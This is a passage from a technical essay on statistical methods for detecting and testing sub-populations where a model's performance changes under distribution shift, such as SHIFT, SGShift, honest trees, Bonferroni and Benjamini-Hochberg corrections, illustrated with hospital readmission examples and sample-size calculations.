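Nobody can test infinitely many regions, but a single region is enough to reject H₀. A region violates the hypothesis if

E_Q[(Z₁(X) − Z₀(X) − τ) · 1{X in A}] > 0.

Each covariate value adds to or subtracts from this average by an amount that doesn't depend on the other values in A, so the best region consists of exactly the values where Z₁(x) − Z₀(x) exceeds τ. With τ = 0.05 in the hospital example, patients with many visits contribute 0.6 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 0.03 and the others contribute 0.4 × (0 − 0.05) = −0.02, so the best region is "many visits". The formula doesn't include ε, so the analyst still has to check that the region is large enough.

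The test of the outcome part works as follows.

1. Split the records of each population into two halves.
2. On the first halves, fit a model of the outcome in each population and use it to estimate Z₀ and Z₁. Train a domain classifier for the density ratio.
3. Mark the covariate values where the estimated Z₁ − Z₀ exceeds τ.
4. On the second halves, estimate the average excess over τ in the marked region, and test whether it is positive.

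Noise in the first halves affects which region the analyst tests, but the second halves are independent of that noise. The test can still miss a real change if the first halves produce a poor region.

### Correcting the bias

The obvious estimate in step 4 subtracts the estimated Z₀(x) and τ from the actual loss of each target record in the marked region, then averages the differences. Any error in the estimate of Z₀ carries over directly to this average, and testing on more records doesn't reduce that error.

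For example, suppose the risk for patients with many visits is 0.30 at both hospitals, but the fitted source model smooths across similar patients and estimates it as 0.26. The model that always predicts "no" then has an estimated error of 26% for these patients at the source and an actual error of 30% at the target. Its error appears to rise by 4 points, which is above a tolerance of 2.

The held-out source records reveal the mistake, because their actual loss in the region is also 0.30. The corrected estimate is

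mean of [loss − Ẑ₀(x) − τ] over target records − mean of w(x) · [loss − Ẑ₀(x)] over source records.

Both means are taken over the marked region. Ẑ₀ is the estimate of Z₀, and w is the estimated density ratio, scaled to average 1 in the region at the source. The second mean removes the false 4 points. If w is 10% too small throughout, the second mean removes only 3.6 points, which leaves an error of 0.4. In general, the remaining bias depends on the *product* of the errors in Ẑ₀ and w, as with the generalized covariance measure.

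In a simulation where only the covariates shifted, the uncorrected test falsely detected an outcome-conditional shift, while the corrected test controlled its type I error. The guarantee holds in large samples if the product of the errors shrinks faster than 1/√n and every target covariate value can occur in the source. Singh and colleagues also keep the domain classifier's probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999 so that a few records can't dominate.

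### What a rejection means

A rejection means that the average rise in loss over the marked region exceeds τ, but the loss may not have risen at every point. Suppose half the patients in the marked region have many visits and their loss rose by 10 points, while the loss for the other half did not change. The average rise is 5 points, so rejecting is correct with a tolerance of τ = 2 points.

This claim is weaker than the simultaneous guarantee of Massiani and colleagues, but it doesn't require a limit on how sharply the relationship can vary. Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to data with dozens of covariates.

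They summarize the marked region with if-then rules, but the test doesn't cover the rules. An analyst who derives the rules from only the first halves of the data could test them directly on the second halves.

### A region that gets worse because of an irrelevant covariate

The covariate part needs a different search, because changing the region changes the mix of people within it. Singh and colleagues show that the best region consists of values where

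(Z₀(x) − λ) · (ω · q(x)/p(x) − 1) ≥ 0,

for some constants λ and ω, which they find by trying a grid of values. Such a region combines high-loss people who became relatively more common with low-loss people who became relatively rarer.

A search like this can find a region where the model gets worse only because the mix of patients in it changed. Suppose half the patients at each hospital have many visits, and the model's error rate is 0.30 for them and 0.10 for the rest. Suppose also that 20% of the source hospital's patients and 80% of the target's live in the city, and that living in the city is unrelated to visits or errors. The overall error rate is then 0.20 at both hospitals. But consider the region containing city patients with many visits and non-city patients with few. At the source, 20% of the patients in this region have many visits, so the error rate is 0.14. At the target, 80%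 have many visits, so the error rate is 0.26.

The error in this region rose by 12 points although neither the relationship nor the share of patients with many visits changed. Singh and colleagues call this collider bias. Before they run the covariate test, they remove covariates that are uncorrelated with the loss. In the readmission data, this left 20 of 27 covariates. A weakly correlated covariate would remain, so some regions of this kind could still appear.

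### Which variables account for the change?

If the first stage rejects its null hypothesis, SHIFT tests possible explanations. For an outcome-conditional shift, a candidate explanation is that a patient's risk in the target population depends only on their risk in the source population and a few chosen variables. Let Z_s(x) be the expected loss if that were true. The null hypothesis is that the average of Z₁ − Z_s is at most τ in every region larger than ε, meaning that the candidate explains the change well enough.

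Suppose that patients with a source risk of 0.30 are of two equally common kinds, those with many emergency visits and those with kidney disease. At the target, the risk rises to 0.40 for patients with many visits and stays at 0.30 for those with kidney disease. A candidate based on the number of visits predicts both risks correctly. If sex is unrelated to the two conditions, a candidate based on sex predicts 0.35 for everyone, which is 5 percentage points too low for patients with many visits. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the null hypothesis is therefore false for sex and true for visits.

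SHIFT flags a variable when the test does *not* reject its null hypothesis. In large samples, if one of the candidates is the true explanation, SHIFT has at most a 5% chance of failing to flag it. But SHIFT can also flag a variable because there are too few data to rule it out. With 100 target patients who have many visits, a rough calculation gives only a 15% chance of rejecting sex as an explanation, so SHIFT would flag sex 85% of the time. With 10,000 such patients, it would almost never flag sex.

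When data are scarce, the first stage therefore finds fewer harmful shifts, while the second flags more variables for each shift found. Singh and colleagues accept the extra flagged variables because they don't want to miss possible fixes. They also test only a limited list of candidate subsets, since the number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the number of variables. In their census data on health insurance, they grouped 34 variables into five categories.

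### Text embeddings

The first stage also works on covariates that have no individual meaning. Singh and colleagues applied it to a language model that classifies online comments as toxic or not. Comments that mention women made up the target population, and all other comments made up the source population. The covariates were the 768 numbers the model uses to represent each comment. The model's accuracy was 1.3% lower in the target population.

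The covariate test gave a p-value of 0.00, which is strong evidence that some region with more than 5% of the comments lost over 5 points of accuracy because its mix of comments changed. The outcome test gave 0.83, which is no evidence of a harmful change in the relationship, but with 768 covariates the test could easily have missed one. The researchers used GPT-4o and their own reading to compare the comments, and found that the target comments in the affected region more often discussed politics, society, race and identity. The second stage would need covariates that people can interpret, such as a comment's topic.

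### Comparing an old model with a new one

In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) train one model on last year's data and another on this year's. They evaluate both on this year's data, which avoids comparing errors on two different populations. If the new model performs better, they say a temporal shift occurred.

This comparison detects changes that don't raise the old model's error. Suppose again that the risk rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and that each year's model predicts that year's risk correctly. The old model's squared error falls from 0.24 to 0.18, which looks like an improvement if you monitor only that error. But the new model's error is 0.09. For correct models, the difference in squared error is d(x)², so increases and decreases in risk can't cancel. Hinder and colleagues prove a related result for yes/no outcomes and squared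 error. If the class of models is flexible enough, the relationship changed if and only if no single model comes close to the best achievable error in both periods.

Ji and colleagues applied their definition to insurance claims from more than 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They used over 15,000 covariates to predict 242 outcomes, such as a first diagnosis of type 2 diabetes or an abnormal glucose test in the next three months. They treated each combination of an outcome and a year as a task, which gave 1,010 tasks. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random person with the outcome gets a higher score than a random person without it. After controlling for false discoveries and requiring a difference of more than 0.01, they found a shift in 98 tasks (9.7%). Sixty-two of these were in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

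The usual method checks whether the old model performs worse on new data than on old data. It found 72 tasks, and only 37 were on both lists. It missed the task of predicting colonoscopies in 2020, when their frequency fell from 1.2% to 0.8%. The 2019 model had a higher AUC in 2020 than in 2019, but the 2020 model was much better still.

The inpatient consultations of 2019 are an example of a local change. Their frequency fell from 7.5% to 1.8% among patients with congestive heart failure, but only from 0.52% to 0.35% overall. Medicare, the US insurance program mainly for people over 65, had stopped paying for these consultations in March 2018. The frequency fell from 1.3% to 0.4% for Medicare patients and stayed at 0.4% for everyone else. The models had no covariate for Medicare membership, so the change appeared among patients with diagnoses that are common in Medicare members.

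The 9.7% figure is not the share of tasks in which the relationship changed. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it can miss a rise in everyone's risk that leaves the ranking the same. The figure can also include tasks in which the relationship did not change. Hinder and colleagues show that covariate shift alone can change the best linear regression, because a straight line has to compromise between different groups of people. The logistic regressions in the claims study have a similar limitation. Ji and colleagues did not try to exclude such cases, because they wanted to find out when a model needs an update.

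### Sub-populations defined by the outcome

Ji and colleagues also searched for affected sub-populations and found at least one in 93.0% of the tasks. They labeled each of this year's records by whether the new model had a lower loss on it than the old model, and trained a decision tree to predict this label from both the covariates and the outcome. They then compared the two models' AUCs on the held-out records that the tree selected.

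They give an example to justify using the outcome. If cancer screening starts at 45 instead of 50, the old model will miss cancers in people aged 45 to 50, so the affected sub-population is people of that age who are diagnosed with cancer. But a hospital can't tell who belongs to this group when it makes predictions.

More seriously, a sub-population of this kind can exist when nothing has changed. For yes/no outcomes, Ji and colleagues prove that their label marks the records where the new prediction is closer to the actual outcome. These are people with the outcome whose score went up and people without it whose score went down. Suppose everyone's risk is 0.30 in both years, and each model is off by one percentage point because of noise.

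| Group | Outcome | Share of patients | Old prediction | New prediction | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 15% | 0.29 | 0.31 | Yes |
| A | No | 35% | 0.29 | 0.31 | No |
| B | Yes | 15% | 0.31 | 0.29 | No |
| B | No | 35% | 0.31 | 0.29 | Yes |

Among all patients, both models have an AUC of 0.5. Among the selected half, the new model gives every patient with the outcome a higher score than every patient without it, so its AUC is 1. The old model's AUC is 0. Held-out records don't solve this problem, because the tree selects them by their outcomes too. Controlling for false discoveries doesn't help either, because the AUCs really differ in this sub-population.

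The effect remains large with more realistic models. Suppose two models each have an AUC of 0.67, about the average for the diagnoses that Ji and colleagues used to choose their methods. Also suppose that, among people with the same outcome, the two models' scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.99. If the tree reproduced the labels perfectly, the AUCs in the selected half would be about 0.70 for the new model and 0.64 for the old one. This difference is nearly six times the threshold of 0.01, although neither model is better.

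In Appendix B.1, Ji and colleagues explain that they chose not to search directly for the sub-population with the largest AUC difference, because two people would be enough to maximize that difference. Their label leads to larger sub-populations, and they require at least 25 patients with the outcome and 25 without it both inside and outside the sub-population. They also require that the new model is not significantly better outside it. The example in the table would meet all these conditions in a large sample. The last condition is easy to meet because the records outside the sub-population are the ones where the old model happened to be closer.

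The choice of a decision tree may also have raised the figure. In a trial with the five most common diagnoses over three years, trees found an affected sub-population in 14 of 15 tasks. Logistic regression found none, although it predicted the labels more accurately, with an AUC of 0.988 compared with 0.960. Ji and colleagues chose trees because they found these sub-populations. But a tree can select people with high new scores among those with the outcome and people with low new scores among those without it. A logistic regression without interaction terms can't switch between high and low scores depending on the outcome. This would explain the difference between the two methods even if no relationship had changed. Random forests also found none. If they consider only a random subset of 15,000 covariates at each split, they may rarely be able to split on the outcome.

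Ji and colleagues checked for noise in one task. The losses of models from 2015 and 2016 differed more than the losses of two models trained on different parts of the 2016 data. However, the labels use only the sign of the difference, so tiny differences count as much as large ones. A better check would be to run the whole sub-population search on pairs of models from the same year, which they do not report doing. Without that check, we don't know how often the search finds a sub-population in same-year pairs, and this background rate could account for most of the gap between 9.7% and 93.0%. Some of the sub-populations are surely real, given the pandemic and the changes in payment rules. But the 93.0% is not good evidence that nearly every task has a region of *covariates* where the relationship changed.

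### Identifying features instead of a region

Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, look for the covariates involved in a change and do not try to find a region. Their method, SGShift, keeps the source model and fits a correction to the target data. For a yes/no outcome,

log-odds of the risk at the target = h(x) + δ₁x₁ + … + δ_K x_K,

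where h(x) is the source model's prediction in log-odds. SGShift chooses the coefficients to minimize the average loss on the target records plus λ·Σ|δⱼ|. This penalty sets most coefficients to zero, and the covariates with nonzero coefficients are the ones involved.

If the risk rises from 0.30 to 0.40 for patients with many visits and nothing else changes, the correct coefficient is about 0.44 for "many visits" and zero for every other covariate. The rise from 0.6 to 0.9 would also get a positive coefficient, so SGShift can find changes that made a model's yes/no predictions more accurate.

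Fitting a correction has an advantage over WhyShift's approach of subtracting one fitted model from another. When the two models are noisy, their difference can depend on many covariates even if the true change involves only one. A correction can also be learned from fewer target records, because the source model already describes the rest of the relationship. If the true correction involves a of the K covariates, the squared error of the coefficients is at most of the order a·log(K)/n, where n is the number of target records, so going from 32 covariates to 1,024 only doubles this bound.

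A nonzero coefficient can also mean that the source model was already wrong in the source population. A variant called SGShift-A adds a second correction that applies to both populations and has a smaller penalty, so it absorbs their shared errors. This works less well for errors at covariate values that are rare in the source, because there are few source records from which to detect them.

Another variant, SGShift-K, guards against false findings. It adds an artificial copy of each covariate, called a knockoff, which has the same correlations with the other covariates but no additional information about the outcome. SGShift-K selects a covariate only if its coefficient is clearly larger than its knockoff's.

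### How well SGShift works

Lyu and colleagues tested these methods on real covariates from three medical data sets. They simulated the outcomes and randomly chose which covariates' effects changed. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing those covariates from the others when only a few effects changed and the source model was of a different type from the model that generated the outcomes. "Sparse difference" means subtracting one fitted model from the other and then running a sparse regression on the difference.

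| Method | Diabetes readmission | COVID-19 hospitalization | Hospital costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhyShift | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Sparse difference | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| SGShift | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SGShift-A | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| SGShift-K | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The comparison with the sparse difference is the most informative, since both methods look for a few covariates. WhyShift is at a disadvantage because it aims to find regions, so Lyu and colleagues had to extract covariates from its trees. The simulated changes also resemble the corrections that SGShift fits. When over 60% of the covariates changed, SGShift-K still scored between 0.82 and 0.93 in the same setting.

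A method can rank covariates well and still miss most of the ones that changed. With formal control of false discoveries, SGShift-K found 91% of the changed covariates in the hospital cost data but only 21% in the diabetes data, again with few changes and a different type of source model. In both datasets, 5% of its findings were false.

Using real outcomes, Lyu and colleagues compared COVID-19 patients diagnosed before 2022 with patients diagnosed in January 2022, after the Omicron variant had emerged. Respiratory failure ranked highest among the covariates. Its coefficient was negative, so it predicted hospitalization less strongly than before. This agrees with clinical studies that found less severe lung disease with Omicron.

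A second case is less convincing. A model that predicts lupus from the activity of 1,000 genes had an AUC of 1.0 among 149 Europeans and 0.84 among 107 Asians, and SGShift-K selected six genes. The perfect score in such a small sample may partly reflect overfitting, which would exaggerate the drop. Lyu and colleagues cite earlier genetic findings that fit the six genes but note that the method isn't designed to identify causes.

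They also looked at 87 pairs of US states in which a model that predicts income performed worse in the second state. In every pair, a correction that used fewer than half of the covariates recovered 90% of the lost performance, and in many pairs fewer than 5% sufficed. So a correction that uses few covariates is often enough for prediction, but those covariates may not be the only ones whose effects changed, because correlated covariates can stand in for each other.

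By default, SGShift gives each covariate a single coefficient for the whole target population. If the risk rises only for patients who are both over 65 and frequent visitors, SGShift may select age and visits, but its correction will also raise the predicted risk of young frequent visitors. In simulations with changes of this kind, SGShift-K identified the covariates with an AUC of about 0.9 even without interaction terms. To learn which combination of values is affected, an analyst has to add interaction terms or search for a region defined by the selected covariates.

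## How many of the regions found are false, and how is that controlled?

If an analyst runs independent 5% tests on 50 separate groups of patients and the relationship changes in none of them, the chance of finding at least one false region is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Most searches consider far more than 50 candidates. Combining 200 covariate conditions, such as "over 65" or "diabetic", two at a time gives 19,900 pairs, about 995 of which would pass a 5% test by chance.

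Many of these pairs describe overlapping groups, so their test results tend to match. Overlap lowers the chance of finding at least one false region, but not the average number of false regions. *Comparing distributions by multiple testing across quantiles or CDF values* (Goldman and Kaplan, 2017) gives an example in which separate 5% tests compare two identical distributions at many quantiles, and at least one test may reject 30% of the time.

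The familywise error rate is the chance of at least one false rejection. A procedure has weak control if it limits this rate when nothing changed, and strong control if it limits the rate regardless of what changed. Running a global test first, and then 50 uncorrected tests if it rejects, gives only weak control. If the relationship changed in one group and the global test detects this, the other 49 tests still have a 92% chance of producing at least one false region.

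### Why the largest gap is too large

Choosing the split with the largest gap has the same effect as testing every possible split and keeping the best result, even if the decision tree runs no explicit tests. With 200 records and ten continuous covariates, a tree has 1,990 possible first splits.

Suppose each of the 50 groups has 100 patients at each hospital and a true risk of 0.30 at both. The measured difference in risk for a group then has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, and the largest measured increase among the 50 averages about 15 points, even though the true risks are the same.

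Selection also exaggerates real changes. If the risk in one group rises from 0.30 to 0.40, a 5% test with these sample sizes rejects only when the measured gap exceeds about 13 points. That happens about a third of the time, and the measured rise then averages between 17 and 18 points instead of 10. Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, explain the bias in the same way. In simulations, they used trees to find differences between treated and untreated people, which is statistically the same task as comparing two populations. When they used the same data to choose the splits and estimate the effects, 90% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 80% to 85% of the time.

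The problem can be worse deeper in a tree. In *Tree-Values*, Neufeld, Gao and Witten (2021) simulated ordinary regression trees and computed 95% intervals for the difference between the two branches of each split. The intervals contained the true difference 83% of the time at the first level, 41% at the second and 55% at the third.

Comparing two populations adds a risk of false splits. Suppose the number of emergency visits affects readmission strongly, but equally at both hospitals. Moving the split point past one patient changes the average only for that patient's hospital, so the estimated gap jumps. With many possible split points, one of these jumps can easily look like a local change. Athey and Imbens reduce the problem by moving small batches of records from both groups at once, which also leaves fewer split points to try.

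### Searching one half and testing the other

The simplest remedy, built into SHIFT, is to search for regions in one half of each population's records and test the result on the other half. If the analyst tests only one region on the second half, an ordinary 5% test has its usual type I error no matter how extensive the search was, and the search no longer inflates the measured gap. However, splitting the records leaves fewer for both the search and the test.

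The two halves must be independent, so all records from one patient belong in the same half. In the insurance claims that Ji and colleagues studied, patients averaged 34 records each. An analyst should also divide the data only once, because redividing until a rule passes means searching the test data too.

Splitting the data protects against noise, but not against gaps caused by differences in covariate mix between the two populations. If those differences create an eight-point gap in readmission among patients over 65, the gap appears in both halves of the data. The test on the second half must therefore still hold the covariates fixed.

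### Honest trees

Athey and Imbens's honest trees use each person's outcome either to place the splits or to estimate the effect within a leaf, but not both.

Knowing that a second sample will supply the estimates also changes which splits are worthwhile. For two populations, with n records in each half, the tree looks for the leaves that maximize

average of (estimated gap)² − (2/n) · Σ [s_Q²/r + s_P²/(1 − r)].

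The sum runs over the leaves. Here s_Q² and s_P² are the outcome variances within a leaf at the target and the source, and r is the target's share of the records. The first term rewards leaves with large gaps, and the second penalizes splits that leave too few records to estimate those gaps well.

In the simulations of Athey and Imbens, the 90% intervals from honest trees contained the true effect 89% to 90% of the time. But trees that used all 1,000 records for both tasks had 7% to 24% less squared error than honest trees that used 500 for each. Hou and Fernández-Loría (2025), in *Honesty in Causal Forests*, found a similar loss of accuracy for forests, which average many trees. Across 7,500 benchmark data sets, honest forests needed up to 27% more data to match the accuracy of forests without honesty. The loss was large when effects differed greatly between people and there were enough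 data to detect the differences, because honest trees had fewer records for finding the right splits. Honesty worked reasonably well when the differences were small or hard to detect.

Hou and Fernández-Loría measure the accuracy of individual predictions. Valid intervals should matter more to an analyst who wants to know whether one rule is real, and they seem worth the loss of accuracy. A single honest tree also separates placing splits from estimating effects more cleanly than a forest does, because in a forest the same record can help place splits in one tree and estimate effects in another.

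An honest tree can avoid losing half its records by ignoring the outcomes when it chooses splits. *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (2015) describes a version that predicts who received the treatment. With two populations, this tree is a domain classifier that predicts which population a record came from, so its leaves tend to separate groups whose share of the population changed. This reduces false gaps caused by differences in the covariate mix. But because the tree doesn't choose splits based on changes in the relationship between covariates and outcome, it may split a changed region badly.

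*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) recommends honest trees for exploring differences in treatment effects without worrying about multiple testing, but this holds only for the thousands of splits the tree considered, not for the leaves it returns. With 1,000 records in each half, honest trees in the most complex simulation of Athey and Imbens had about 12 leaves. If each leaf gets an independent 95% interval, there is a 46% chance that at least one of the 12 misses the true value. An analyst who reports the most striking leaf still needs one of the corrections below.

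### Correcting for the number of rules

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With five rules, a rule is declared significant only if its p-value is at most 0.01, which keeps the familywise error rate at or below 5%. The correction gives strong control of this error rate, even when the rules overlap.

The correction is much stricter if the analyst searches and tests on the same data, because it must cover every rule that the search *could* have returned. For 19,900 pairs of conditions, the threshold is 0.0000025, which requires a gap of about 4.7 standard errors. In the earlier example with 800 source and 600 target patients, a rise in risk from 0.30 to 0.40 is about 3.9 standard errors. A rule with that gap would pass easily if it were the only one tested on fresh data, but it would usually fail as one of 19,900.

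The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (1995) instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all findings. The share is zero when there are no findings. To limit this rate to 5% across m tests, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05·k/m. The analyst then declares a finding for the largest p-value at or below its threshold and for every smaller one. Here are five rules tested on held-out data.

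| Rule | p-value | Threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65, many visits | 0.004 | 0.01 | Declared | Declared |
| Over 80, diabetic | 0.022 | 0.02 | Declared | Not declared |
| Lives alone, many visits | 0.028 | 0.03 | Declared | Not declared |
| Kidney disease | 0.045 | 0.04 | Not declared | Not declared |
| Under 40 | 0.300 | 0.05 | Not declared | Not declared |

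The second rule misses its own threshold but still passes because the third rule meets its threshold. Without correction, four rules would have passed.

The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. For arbitrary dependence, the thresholds must be lowered further (by a factor of 2.28 with five tests), and only the first rule would pass here.

Near-duplicate rules can make the results of Benjamini-Hochberg misleading even when its guarantee holds. Suppose a search returns 20 rules, and 19 of them are slight variations on one real change, with tiny p-values. At the 5% level, the remaining rule then passes with a p-value of 0.05, as if it were the only one tested. The expected share of false findings among the 20 rules is still small, but a reader who merges the 19 variations sees two findings, one of which may well be false. Bonferroni is usually the better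 choice for a short list that somebody will act on rule by rule, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits a long list for further screening.

### The largest statistic, and certifying a group

Bonferroni is wasteful when the candidate regions overlap heavily. A bootstrap of the largest statistic takes the overlap into account. Singh and colleagues use a multiplier bootstrap to get the p-values of SHIFT, and the same idea works for a fixed list of regions:

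1. Estimate the gap in each region and divide it by its standard error.
2. Express each estimated gap as an average of contributions from individual records, and subtract the mean from these contributions.
3. Multiply each record's contributions by a random number from a standard normal distribution, using the same number in every region that contains the record. This simulates the noise in all the regions together.
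4. Divide each simulated gap by its standard error and write down the largest absolute value.
5. Repeat many times, and declare a difference wherever the real value from step 1 exceeds the 95th percentile of the recorded values.

For 50 independent regions, the cutoff is about 3.3 standard errors, almost the same as with Bonferroni. If the 50 regions contain nearly the same people, it falls toward 1.96. In large samples, the procedure has strong control because it reports a false region only if the largest noise among the unchanged regions exceeds the cutoff, and that noise cannot be larger than the largest noise among all regions.

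Goldman and Kaplan prove strong control in the same way for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest difference between two distribution functions. They also show that this test is insensitive in the tails, because it doesn't divide each difference by its standard error and its cutoff therefore depends on the noise in the middle. For example, if the null hypothesis is that 20 observations come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the test fails to reject at the 10% level even when five of them exceed one million. With regions, a cutoff based on raw gaps would depend mostly on the smallest, noisiest regions, so the test could miss a moderate change in a large region.

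The cutoff also gives intervals that hold for all regions at once, much like the simultaneous bands of Massiani and colleagues. An analyst can use them both to flag problems and to certify that groups are safe. For example, a hospital that examines 50 separate groups and tolerates a rise in risk of up to 5 points can certify a group as safe if its whole interval is at or below 5 points, and flag it if the whole interval is above 5.

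- A group with a measured rise of 12 points and a standard error of 1.5 has an interval from about 7 to 17. The analyst flags it.
- A rise of 1 point with a standard error of 1 gives an interval from about −2 to 4. The analyst certifies that the rise is below 5 points.
- A rise of 3 points with a standard error of 2.5 gives an interval from about −5 to 11, so the group remains undecided.

An ordinary test would label both of the last two groups "not significant". A certificate still applies only to the group's average, so a rise for some members may cancel a fall for others.

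### Selective inference for trees

Selective inference uses all the records for both the search and the test, and corrects the p-value for this reuse. Neufeld and colleagues do this for the two branches of a split in a regression tree. They work out which differences in mean outcome between the branches would still lead the algorithm to produce the same two branches, with everything else in the data held fixed. The p-value compares the observed difference only with those differences.

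In a simplified case, the gap has a standard error of 1 and the tree splits only if the gap exceeds 2 in either direction. An observed gap of 2.3 has an ordinary p-value of 0.02. But when there is no true difference, 47% of the gaps that produce a split are at least this large, so the selective p-value is 0.47. A gap of 4 still has a small selective p-value, 0.001.

In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues, the selective intervals contained the true difference 95% of the time at every level of the tree. Their method also detected more of the true splits than sample splitting, which built the tree from only half the records. However, the intervals can be extremely wide when a small change in the data would produce a different tree, which often happens when the true differences are small.

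Bakshi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference with Randomized Regression Trees*, add random noise to the score used to choose the tree's splits. They still use the full data set for inference and report much more power than with data splitting. According to the review *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), which compares these methods with data splitting, their theoretical guarantees require the variance of the outcome to be known. Data splitting doesn't require this.

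Neufeld and colleagues also assume normally distributed outcomes, which rules out yes/no outcomes such as readmission. *Selective Inference for CART with Binary Outcomes* (2026) extends the approach to these outcomes. In simulations with 200 or 400 records, a randomized version of its test rejected in 3.8% to 5.3% of cases at the first level of the tree, close to the usual 5%. A non-randomized version rejected in at most 2.8%, so it is safe but probably has less power.

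These methods compare regions within one population, whereas the question here is whether the source and the target differ within a region. Transforming the outcome could adapt the methods to this question. Each target record gets the value Y/π(x) and each source record gets −Y/(1 − π(x)), where π(x) is again the probability of coming from the target. The average of this new outcome at x is d(x), so a regression tree can search for regions where the average is large, and the method of Neufeld and colleagues for the mean of a single region could test whether that region's mean is zero. But the new outcome is far from normal, its variance changes with x, and π(x) is an estimate, so sample splitting is safer for now when comparing two hospitals.

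### Where the published searches fall short

In their scan of insurance claims, Ji and colleagues tested a task only if the new model was significantly better than the old one on validation data. They then applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to the results. The screening reduces the number of tests to correct for, and it is legitimate because the final p-values came from separate test data.

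The 5% limit applies to the whole list of findings across hundreds of tasks, not to the regions within each task. As described, the algorithm also pools the tests for whole populations with those for sub-populations. The final list has 98 findings for whole populations and over 900 for sub-populations. About 50 false findings would be consistent with a 5% rate, and the guarantee doesn't rule out most of them being among the 98.

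After the correction, Ji and colleagues also removed differences of 0.01 or less. This filter makes sense clinically but can raise the share of findings that are false. If 5 of 100 findings are false and the filter removes 60 real but small differences, 5 of the remaining 40 are false, or 12.5%.

SHIFT tests the region that its detector marks but not the if-then rules that summarize this region, and Singh and colleagues don't report how closely the two match. Suppose the detector marks 500 patients whose average loss rose by 5 points, and the rule covers 400 of them. If the entire rise occurred among the other 100, at 25 points each, the test would correctly detect a change in the marked region, but the displayed rule would describe only patients for whom nothing changed.

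A detector can also return a significant result but find the wrong patients. In one simulation, Singh and colleagues changed the covariates in a known subgroup. SHIFT detected a harmful shift in 94% of the runs, but its accuracy in recovering the subgroup was only 41.9%. An analyst who wants to support a rule therefore has to test the rule itself.

WhyShift and DiffSub return rules without testing them. Xu and Vreeken suggest finding several subgroups by removing each one from the data and searching again, but each additional search is another opportunity to mistake noise for a real subgroup. An analyst can run WhyShift or DiffSub on half the data and test the resulting rules on the other half.

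Even a held-out half of the data gives less protection against false findings when it is reused. An analyst who keeps adjusting a failed rule and retesting it at the 5% level has a 64% chance of a false success within 20 attempts, if the attempts are independent. Setting a maximum number of attempts in advance and applying a Bonferroni correction for that number controls this risk, provided that the analyst learns only whether each attempt passed and stops at the first success. An analyst who also sees the estimated gaps can fit the next rule to the noise. The risk is particularly high with public data sets, because many research groups may already have searched the same records.

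A poor density ratio can also create a false region that passes a held-out test. Suppose patients with many visits make up 1% of the source and 60% of the target, and at both hospitals their risk is 30%, while everyone else's is 10%. Each source patient with many visits should have a weight of 60. If the domain classifier underestimates this weight and gives them 30, the weighted source has a risk of 18.6%, while the target has 22%. The weights alone cause this apparent rise of 3.4 points. It will also appear in the held-out half, and a larger sample will only make it more significant. The correction that SHIFT uses reduces this error, but it relies on the source patients with many visits, and a sample of 4,000 contains only about 40 of them.

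Checking the covariates can reveal this mistake, since 43% of the source has many visits after weighting instead of the correct 60%. An analyst can also run a placebo test by drawing two samples, both from the source, and choosing one so that its covariate mix resembles the target's. The relationship is the same in both samples, so if the full procedure keeps finding regions, its findings for the real target are suspect too.

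### A procedure for a rule that others can trust

1. Choose the smallest region and the smallest change that matter, and the maximum number of rules to test, before looking at any outcomes.
2. Divide each population's records at random into a search half and a test half, with all of a person's records in the same half. Lock the test half away.
3. Restrict the search to covariate values that are reasonably common in both populations. Then use any search method on the first half.
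4. Write each rule in its final form, with rounded thresholds, before opening the test half. If the search produced a black-box detector, convert it to a rule at this stage.
5. Test exactly those rules on the second half, with a method that holds the covariates fixed. Apply Bonferroni or a bootstrap of the largest statistic.
6. Check that the weighted covariates match within each rule, repeat the test with another domain classifier, and run the placebo test.
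7. Report the gap from the test half with its interval, the number of records from each population, and every rule tested, including those that failed.
8. Test the surviving rules again on records that arrive later.

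## How much data does it take to find a region?

The easiest case is a region that the analyst fixed before seeing any outcomes. Suppose patients over 65 with many emergency visits make up 5% of the target hospital's patients, and their risk of readmission is 0.30 at the source and 0.40 at the target. To compare the two risks, the analyst needs

n = (z_α + z_β)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

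patients in the region from each hospital. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two risks, z_α is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. This gives 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01 ≈ 353. Only one target patient in 20 belongs to the region, so a random sample has to include about 7,060 target patients with known outcomes.

The number of patients needed is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the gap between the risks, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number. Detecting a rise from 0.30 to 0.35 takes 1,374 patients from each hospital. Extra source records reduce the number of target patients needed, but even with unlimited source records, the analyst needs 188 target patients in the region to detect the 10-point rise.

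Detecting the change takes far less data if you look only at the right region. If everyone else's risk stays at 0.10, the hospital's overall rate rises only from 0.11 to 0.115, and detecting that rise would take about 63,000 patients from each hospital.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), who present *KAISEN*, a procedure for auditing clinical risk models, point out that a model's miss rate depends only on people who have the outcome. To detect a rise in the miss rate from 0.30 to 0.40 among readmitted patients, the analyst needs 353 *readmitted* patients in the region from each hospital. At the readmission risks above, that means about 1,200 source patients and 900 target patients.

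### The price of searching

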